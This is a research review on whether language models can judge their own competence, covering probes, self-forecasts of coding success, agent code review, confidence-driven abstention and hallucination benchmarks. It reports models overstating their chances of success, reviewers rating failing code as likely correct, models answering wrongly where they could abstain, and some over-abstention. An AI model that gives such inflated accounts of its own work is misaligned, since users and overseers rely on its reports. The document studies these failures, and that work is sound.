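The tests also changed the scene much more than the action. The new target objects and positions probably required some new movements, but no group of recordings tested unfamiliar commands separately. Mei and colleagues chose gripper attachments that would not noticeably change how the robot moved. The experiment therefore does not show whether the confidence map would turn red if the robot made a familiar-looking movement whose result was missing from the training data, such as opening its gripper halfway through a lift.

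## Whether language models can judge their own competence

Ensembles, repeated sampling and conformal prediction all assess a model from the outside. Asking the model whether it is competent to answer would be simpler, but that works only under three conditions. The model's internal activity must differ between questions it will get right and those it will get wrong. Its stated confidence must reflect that difference. It must act on its confidence, for instance by abstaining or asking for help. All three conditions must also hold for unfamiliar kinds of question.

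A model can have some of these abilities and lack others. For example, a model asked about drug B in patients over 65 might contain a signal that its answer is probably wrong but still report 90% confidence. Or it might report 40% confidence and still recommend the drug. Most studies test only one or two of the four abilities, so their conclusions can seem to conflict even when they are compatible.

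### Early results on familiar and new tasks

The best-known early study is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). It mainly tested models without post-training, the largest with 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers had a model write an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. When the largest model gave an answer more than a 50% chance of being true, that answer was right far more often than its answers were overall.

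They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the model learned to give a probability of about two-thirds. They then tested the predictor on other tasks. The table gives its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on every task except school maths |
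|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Supplying a passage's missing word | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The predictor trained only on trivia did better than chance on everything, but it was weak outside trivia and arithmetic. More varied training helped even on school maths, which neither version had trained on.

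Calibration worsened more than discrimination did. On the missing-word task, the trivia-trained predictor gave low probabilities to almost every question. On school maths it was mostly underconfident, while the version with broader training was overconfident. So on a new kind of task the estimates could be too high or too low, and a user without an answer key could not tell which.

Much of what the predictor learned may have been which questions are hard for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two models with the same design but different training text, and tested them on trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly. The average predicted probability that a model would answer correctly was 46–48% on the questions that only it got right, and about 41% on those that only the other got right. The predictors had therefore learned only a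 little that was specific to each model.

The estimates also depended on the information in the prompt. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it could name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% once the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. That increase is sensible, but mistaken hints about how to solve a maths problem also raised the estimates somewhat. A persuasive but wrong argument about an unseen action might raise a model's confidence in the same way.

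### Reading competence before the answer

A model's internal activity may carry information about its competence that its stated confidence leaves out. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are small classifiers that take the internal activity as input. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used one of the simplest kinds in *No Answer Needed*. They recorded the model's activity at the last word of each question, before it had written anything. They then subtracted the average activity for the questions it went on to get wrong from the average for those it got right. This gives a direction, and the further a new question's activity lies along it, the more likely the model should be to answer correctly.

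They found this direction using only trivia questions, then tested it on other subjects. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models. The last column comes from a classifier that used only the text of the question, not the model's internal activity.

| Questions | Internal activity | Stated confidence | Text of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
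| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| When a notable person was born | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| School maths problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

On factual questions, a probe of the model's internal activations predicted whether its answers were correct much better than its stated confidence did. The gap was larger for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its stated confidence was no better than chance on any of the four kinds of factual question, while the probe scored between 0.68 and 0.80. The probe also transferred to new subjects better than the text-based classifier did, so it was detecting more than which topics are hard.

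On school maths, the probe failed for every model, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60. But directions learned from the maths problems themselves did reasonably well on other maths problems. The models therefore contained a signal about maths, but the probe trained on trivia questions did not detect it. Training a probe for questions about unseen actions might likewise require many such questions with known answers, which are not available.

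A more flexible probe can recover some of the signal. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted whether a small reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, would succeed when it reasoned at length. In one comparison, a probe that used a single direction had an AUROC of 0.64, and one that could combine features in more complicated ways had an AUROC of 0.76.

In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) present a method that needs no training examples, so it is easy to apply to a new subject. They ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately, yes or no, and take a weighted average of the probability of "yes" at many points inside the network, rather than reading only the final reply. The signal was weak in their smallest model, which had 3.8 billion parameters, with an AUROC of 0.65 on trivia and 0.61 on science questions.

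### Forecasting success at coding tasks

Software tasks have clear outcomes, so they are useful for testing whether models can predict their own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments with Llama, GPT and Claude models.

In one study, researchers asked each language model to estimate its chance of completing each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had it attempt them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, and the stronger ones also seemed better at predicting which tasks they would complete. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend.

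In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for each task it accepted and completed, and lost $1 for each one it accepted and failed. It could see its earlier offers, decisions and results. Barkan and colleagues ran this 512 times per model and chose the tasks so that the model could complete half of them. A model that accepted every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that judged its own ability perfectly would average 50 cents per offer.

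GPT-4.1 stayed highly overconfident and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a model can complete five of ten tasks and rates them like this:

| Stated chance of success | Tasks | Can complete |
|---|---|---|
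| 80% | 6 | 4 |
| 60% | 4 | 1 |

If the model accepts every task where it estimates its chance of success at above 50%, it takes all ten and earns $5 − $5 = $0. If it lowers every estimate by 20 points after experiencing failures, it takes only the first six and earns $4 − $2 = $2. The AUROC is 0.7 in both cases because the order of the estimates is the same.

No model's estimates became fully realistic. Even after failing half the tasks in its record, each model still predicted that it would complete more than half. However, the models' decisions were close to rational given these estimates. They accepted the offers that would have been worth accepting if the estimates had been right, with some extra caution about losses.

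In the third experiment, ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 realistic software problems that take many steps (one problem was left out for technical reasons). The researchers asked for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. It then rose gradually on the other problems too, and this improvement disappeared. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and only four of the ten models ended with clearly better discrimination than they started with. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the rest.

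The first two experiments switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could have used it to solve a short task before giving its forecast. Their results may therefore understate what reasoning models can do with it switched on. The newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are also well behind current models.

### Reviewing finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro. One agent tried to solve each problem, and another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after reviewing the finished code. In a third version, the reviewer was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

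| Kaddour and colleagues' results | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-hunting review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished code did not help the models predict whether it would work, and may have made their predictions worse. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the attempt than in an ordinary review, though with only 100 problems, none of the differences is reliable on its own. In one case, an agent put the chance of success at 45% because the task depended on a technical name it might not find. The reviewer saw plausible code and put the chance at 82%, but the code failed.

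Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, so it got no better at telling them apart. The other two lowered their estimates more for bad code than for good code, which suggests that they found real bugs.

Agreement among several models does not show that their forecasts are right. Before each attempt, all three models forecast whether the problem would be solved. Their forecasts matched 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

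### Whether confidence drives abstention

A model could hold a signal of likely error without using it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran and colleagues, tested this in four phases:

1. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave its chosen option, and adjusted these probabilities to match its accuracy on other questions. They also asked it to state its confidence in words.
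2. They repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, mainly those where its confidence in phase 1 had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or topic did.
3. They changed the confidence signal directly in another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added or subtracted the difference while it answered new ones. Abstention was 66.5% at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest.
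4. They told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, and varied that level from 0 to 100%. Higher levels led to more abstention, and the confidence from phase 1 still predicted which questions a model would decline.

The third phase is the strongest evidence because it shows the effect of changing the signal. About two-thirds of that effect came through confidence shifting from abstaining to the other options. Another quarter came from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

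The confidence that drives abstention may still be a poor guide to competence. In Gemma, internal activity just before the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. GPT-4o was 69.1% accurate on the questions it chose to answer in phase 2, not much above its original 63.7%. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, it would have correctly answered about 60% of the questions it declined.

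The confidence that the models stated in words was even less accurate than the probabilities, but it helped predict whether they would abstain in all four models tested. So a model can act on a self-assessment that contains little information about whether its answer is right.

### How these results fit together

The studies seem to disagree about how cautious models are. The models Barkan and colleagues tested accepted too many jobs, while GPT-4o abstained too often. The ten models Wang and colleagues tested answered almost every question, whatever the penalty.

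These results are compatible if a model's confidence determines which questions it declines first, while the wording of the prompt largely determines how many it declines. In their second phase, Kumaran and colleagues warned GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe. Barkan and colleagues offered paid work at even odds, and a model that overestimates its ability will accept most such offers. Moon's experiment, in which one added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%, also fits this explanation.

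A model can be very overconfident and still rank its answers better than chance, because the ranking is separate from the level of confidence. A model that predicts 77% success and achieves 22% has the level wrong. A statistician can correct this using a record of past results, without changing the model. For GPT-5.2 Codex, such a correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 42 percentage points to 1. But with an AUROC of 0.58, most of the corrected estimates must lie close to its overall success rate of 35%. They would be right on average but would do little to identify the code that works.

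The ranking is harder to repair because it depends on information in the model, and some of that information is lost between the model's internal activity and its reply. The probes show this loss for factual questions, and Nguyen and colleagues found it for the circuit that controls whether the model abstains. An unseen action also has no record of past results that could be used to correct the level, unless forecasts of similar actions can substitute for one.

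### Training models to assess themselves

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its stated confidence makes no difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), used reinforcement learning to train calibrated confidence as well. One reward that does this subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence q. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is

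p² − (q − p)²

The second part is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. The first part grows with p, so the model is also rewarded for being right more often. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it says 60%, 0.27 if it says 90% and 0.20 if it says 100%. As with any reward based on correctness, someone must know the right answers to the training questions.

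Training a model to judge its own ability can also change that ability. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems and learns to predict exactly which ones. If the training damages it so badly that it can now solve only 6, at least 54 of its 60 predictions of success are wrong, even though all its predictions match the training labels.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. They labelled each problem by having the original model try it five times. Some models then learned to imitate the labels. Others wrote out their reasoning before deciding, and reinforcement learning rewarded them when the decision matched the label. After training, the researchers measured each model's ability again and judged its decisions against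 the new results.

Each score below is the average of a model's accuracy at recognising problems it can solve and its accuracy at recognising problems it can't. A perfect score is 1. The figure in brackets is the share of its original problem-solving performance that the model kept.

| Yang and colleagues' results | Before training | Imitating labels | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 0.51 | 0.41 (13%) | 0.80 (101%) |
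| Qwen3 14B, maths | 0.51 | 0.73 (84%) | 0.75 (101%) |
| Qwen3 14B, science | 0.45 | 0.20 (7%) | 0.57 (100%) |
| OLMo2 7B, maths | 0.74 | 0.30 (2%) | 0.89 (102%) |

Imitating bare labels often severely damaged the models' ability, perhaps because they learned to reply with a single word instead of working through the problem. Imitating labels with written reasons did much less damage, and on science it gave Qwen3 14B a slightly better score than reinforcement learning did (0.61). On maths, Yang and colleagues also tried several forms of imitation that mostly preserved the ability of two smaller models. These methods still scored at most 0.75, against about 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same comparison, so lost ability does not fully explain the gap.

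Some of the skill carried over to new subjects. Models trained on science scored 0.78–0.79 on maths, almost as well as those trained on maths. When trained on maths and tested on science, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.63 and the 4-billion one only 0.51. On 722 programming problems, which neither had trained on, the best scores rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and from 0.41 to 0.63. But the models still chose to attempt 83–92% of them, and a single attempt succeeded only 57–68% of the time.

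The models in Yang and colleagues' study had learned more than which problems are hard in general. The study compared each model's decisions with its own success rate and with that of an unrelated model, OLMoE. After controlling for OLMoE's success, the decisions still correlated with the model's own success at 0.22 to 0.32. After controlling for the model's own success, they correlated with OLMoE's at no more than 0.09. Karvonen and colleagues' models, by contrast, were as good at predicting each other's behaviour as their own. The two tests differ, however, since Yang and colleagues' models had to judge whether they could solve a problem, while Karvonen and colleagues' had to predict how editing a prompt would change their behaviour.

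A language model's ability to judge its own competence is already useful when a stronger model is available. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 69% of a set of maths problems correctly on its own. When it handed the problems it judged too hard to a stronger model, accuracy on the whole set rose to 80%. Handing over the same number of problems at random gave 72%.

A computer can check the answers in all these subjects. Moving from maths to programming is a real change, but a much smaller one than moving to forecasting the effects of an untried policy, where nobody can label the training questions by checking five attempts.

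### Current abstention and hallucination figures

The best current figures cover factual questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the leading score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of the factual test mentioned earlier. Its accuracy is high, but its record on abstention is mixed. The table shows the share of questions that Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, answered wrongly, out of those they did not answer correctly. The figures for Fable 5.1 come from the older version of the test.

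| | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, older version | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, current version | 79% | 12% | 57% |

The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the improvement is probably real. But when Claude Fable 5.2 lacked the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time. It leads because it answers more questions correctly, rather than because it is especially good at recognising when it lacks the answer.

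Artificial Analysis calls the last column the hallucination rate, and other models do far better by this measure. Two configurations of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, though it is too small to store many facts. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate is impressive only in a model that also answers many questions correctly.

Newer models aren't always better at abstaining. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

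The figures also depend on details of the test that readers rarely see. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later that day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. Astra's reported rate is much lower than Sol's in both versions, but the change of method halved it. OpenAI's rate and Artificial Analysis' rate are different measures, so the 2% can't be meaningfully compared with the 57%.

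### Does judging an answer require the missing skill?

A simple argument suggests that self-assessment must fail exactly where people need it:

1. Telling whether an answer is right takes the same knowledge or skill as producing it.
2. A model that is not competent to answer a question lacks that knowledge or skill.
3. So it cannot tell that its answer is wrong.

Step 1 is not true in general, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone who can multiply can check whether 83 and 97 do. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar advantage in language models, whose ability to judge answers seemed to improve faster with size than their ability to produce them.

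A model can also recognise that it can't answer a question without knowing the answer, just as someone who speaks no Hungarian knows that they can't translate a Hungarian poem. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma work this way, responding to an unfamiliar name rather than to the missing facts about the person. A record of past failures is also useful, even without insight into any particular task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more by turning down more work, although it got no better at choosing which work to turn down.

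Some failures that look like a lack of skill happen because the model did not use a skill it has. In an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of being right to a small code change that in fact failed. A bug-hunting reviewer running on the same model noticed that another part of the program would discard the new information, and gave the change a 25% chance.

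The argument still holds when the model has no sign that knowledge is missing. Wu and Xiao's models did worst on ordinary words that a document had redefined, because the usual meaning gave no sign of a problem. If the training data omitted a danger of drug B for older patients, that gap would be just as hard to detect, however carefully the model checked its answer.

A language model can judge some aspects of its competence on unseen actions much better than others. It can often work out from the record of past actions that nobody has tried an action, and what the closest precedents are, but not whether the action will behave like those precedents.

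A model may still be able to estimate roughly how far such forecasts tend to miss. In Vivalt's test on new economics trials, most models' ranges contained the result about as often as they should have, which is far better calibration than the coding agents achieved. A model could do this without identifying which of its forecasts were wrong, if it could estimate well how much the results of such trials usually vary. But the same ranges would be too narrow for an action that breaks the usual pattern, and the model would have no past errors on such actions to learn that from.
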